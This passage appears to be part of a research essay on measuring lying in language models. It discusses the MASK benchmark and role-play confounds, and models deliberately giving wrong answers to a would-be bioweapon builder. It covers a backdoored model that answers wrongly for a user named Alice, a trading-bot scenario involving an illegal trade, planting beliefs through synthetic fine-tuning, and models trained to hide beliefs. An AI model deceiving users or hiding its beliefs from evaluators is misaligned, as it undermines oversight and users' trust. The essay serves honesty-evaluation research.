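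Chance can produce apparent lies as well. In a stricter version of MASK, Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once, which raised GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5 to 63.0 percent. Suppose that, with or without pressure, a model has a 90 percent chance of saying that the backup is complete each time it is asked. If it is asked directly three times, it has a 73 percent chance of giving the same answer every time, and so of seeming to have a settled belief. In ten replies under pressure, it has a 65 percent chance of denying at least once that the backup is complete. An evaluator who repeats the pressured question ten times should repeat the neutral one ten times too.

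### Lies told in character

So far the difficulty has been establishing what the model believes. But lying also requires intending someone to accept the statement as true, and Ren and colleagues say they built this intent into their scenarios instead of checking for it.

In 27 percent of the private examples, the prompt supplies the relevant fact, and MASK counts that fact as the model's belief without using neutral questions to check. Smith and colleagues describe one example in which the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, then assured him in a steady voice that all the documents were safe.

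MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in the White House, since it seemed to treat the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" knows it's false, but she isn't trying to fool anyone. The same doubt applies to a well-known test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, makes an illegal trade on a tip, and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade.

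How testers treat role-play may greatly affect the results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported a dishonesty rate of 27 percent on a modified version of MASK, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. It suggested that the newer model might have improved because it followed instructions better. By August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gave rates of 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 percent for Grok 4.6 on "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role.

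The reported rate of lying by xAI's models fell almost to zero in four months. But neither document gives scores for the same model under both grading rules, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the models and how much from the grading.

Leaving out role-play makes sense if the aim is to measure lies, but the user may not know that the model is playing a role. If a company tells a model to act as its sales representative, a customer could believe a false claim about a product whether or not the model treats the conversation as fiction. Developers should therefore publish the rate both including and excluding role-play.

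### Prompts that change the belief

A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that its statement under pressure is false but sincere. Smith and colleagues think this happened when Gemini, told that it was Qwen, held on to its new identity. An evaluator who compared its answers with and without that prompt would conclude that it was lying.

They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just following instructions, because a small change of wording made a large difference. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it went back to being Gemini as soon as they said it could stop. It also dropped characters that were obviously fictional. This is a good reason to distinguish the cases, but it doesn't prove that Gemini's belief changed. A model could have learned to defend an identity that its instructions present as fact and to drop one that they present as a pretence, without believing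 anything different in the two cases.

### One statement is too little

An evaluation can mislabel a response as deceptive even when the model's belief is clear. In an early version of one dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A model that answers wrongly, when it can normally get the question right, seems to have lied to prevent harm. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have wanted both to refuse and to obey the instruction to reply with a letter, though they allow that it may have tried to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

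In another example, a visitor asks the model whether a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. They do, and the model says so, but it invents reassuring details, including a pest control company already dealing with the problem. MASK labels this reply honest because it checks only the model's answer about whether the staff know. When Smith and colleagues had another model look for lies in whole conversations, its verdicts often differed from MASK's. They think this matters less for comparing how often models lie, which is MASK's main purpose, than for deciding whether a particular reply is a lie.

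Strategic deception is even harder to establish, because it means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may know the right answers, but it is probably responding to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. An evaluator could test this by having Alice say that she already knows the answer, then checking whether the model still gives a wrong one even though it can't deceive her.

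Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, which makes the label fairly clear. But if researchers treat every other case as honest, they will miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to test a lie detector without labelling any statements. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one can use the detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector is probably useful. The researchers would have to vary the game, though, because in Werewolf, for instance, a supposed lie detector might only have learned to recognise the werewolf.

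### Planting a belief

All these difficulties would be easier to handle if the evaluator already knew what the model believed. Researchers have tried to make this possible with synthetic document fine-tuning. They generate documents about an imaginary world in which some claim is true, train a model on them, and hope that it comes to believe the claim.

If evaluations can rely on these criteria, they can distinguish lying from being wrong. Suppose training has convinced a model that a certain backup program always leaves out the last table, when it doesn't. The model's honest answer will then be false, and if it lies, it will say something true. A lie detector that only checked answers against the facts would label the honest answer a lie and the lie honest.

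However, training a model on a claim doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Smith and colleagues cite *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025), which investigated how deeply models believe implanted facts. Training only sometimes implanted the belief, and was less likely to work when the claim was implausible. The model may also treat the claim as part of a role, or assert it in some contexts and not in others. Smith and colleagues conclude that checking whether a model believes an implanted claim requires much the same tests as checking any other belief.

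An implanted belief therefore can't provide an independent standard for all the tests at once, but it can help to check one test against others. An evaluator could train two copies of the same model, one on documents saying the program leaves out the last table and the other on documents saying it copies everything. She could check whether the two models give different advice, draw different conclusions and accept different bets. If they do, she has good reason to think the training changed what they believe, and she can use the pair to assess a truth probe that played no part in the check. If they differ only when she asks them directly about the program, they may just have learned to recite a sentence.

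The same pair could show whether a belief holds up as the stakes rise. The evaluator would give both copies the same decision, first with a possible loss of 10 and then with a possible loss of 100. If both declined at the higher loss, she could compare their answers to questions and their other choices in that conversation. Persistent differences would suggest that what the training had implanted was still affecting them, even though neither would delete the original. Those differences might still not settle whether each copy had an outright belief or only a high credence.

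Checking what a model believes becomes harder when researchers also train it to hide the belief, because they can no longer rely on asking it. Smith and colleagues recommend using beliefs that also affect what the model does when it isn't asked about them. They describe models that had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman without saying so, and whose replies still depended on the assumed gender.

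### What an evaluation should report

Suppose an evaluator reports that the assistant lied about backups in 12 percent of tests. Nobody could interpret this figure without knowing how she arrived at it, so her report should cover four things.

- **Bearer.** She should name the version of the model, give its instructions, and say whether the belief and the suspect statement come from the same conversation, from copies of one conversation, or from unrelated ones.
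- **Test.** She should give the exact questions or decisions that she used to measure belief, and how often she repeated them. She should report evasions and missing beliefs separately, because both can make a model look more honest. If she measured credence, she should say how low it had to be for a statement to count as a lie.
- **Contexts.** She should describe the neutral and the pressured prompts, say whether role-play counted as lying, and report any check on whether the pressured prompt had changed the model's belief.
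- **Stakes.** She should state what the model, or anyone relying on it, stood to gain or lose in each context. If she measured the belief at a possible loss of 10 and recorded the statement at 100, she should say why she thinks the belief was the same at both.
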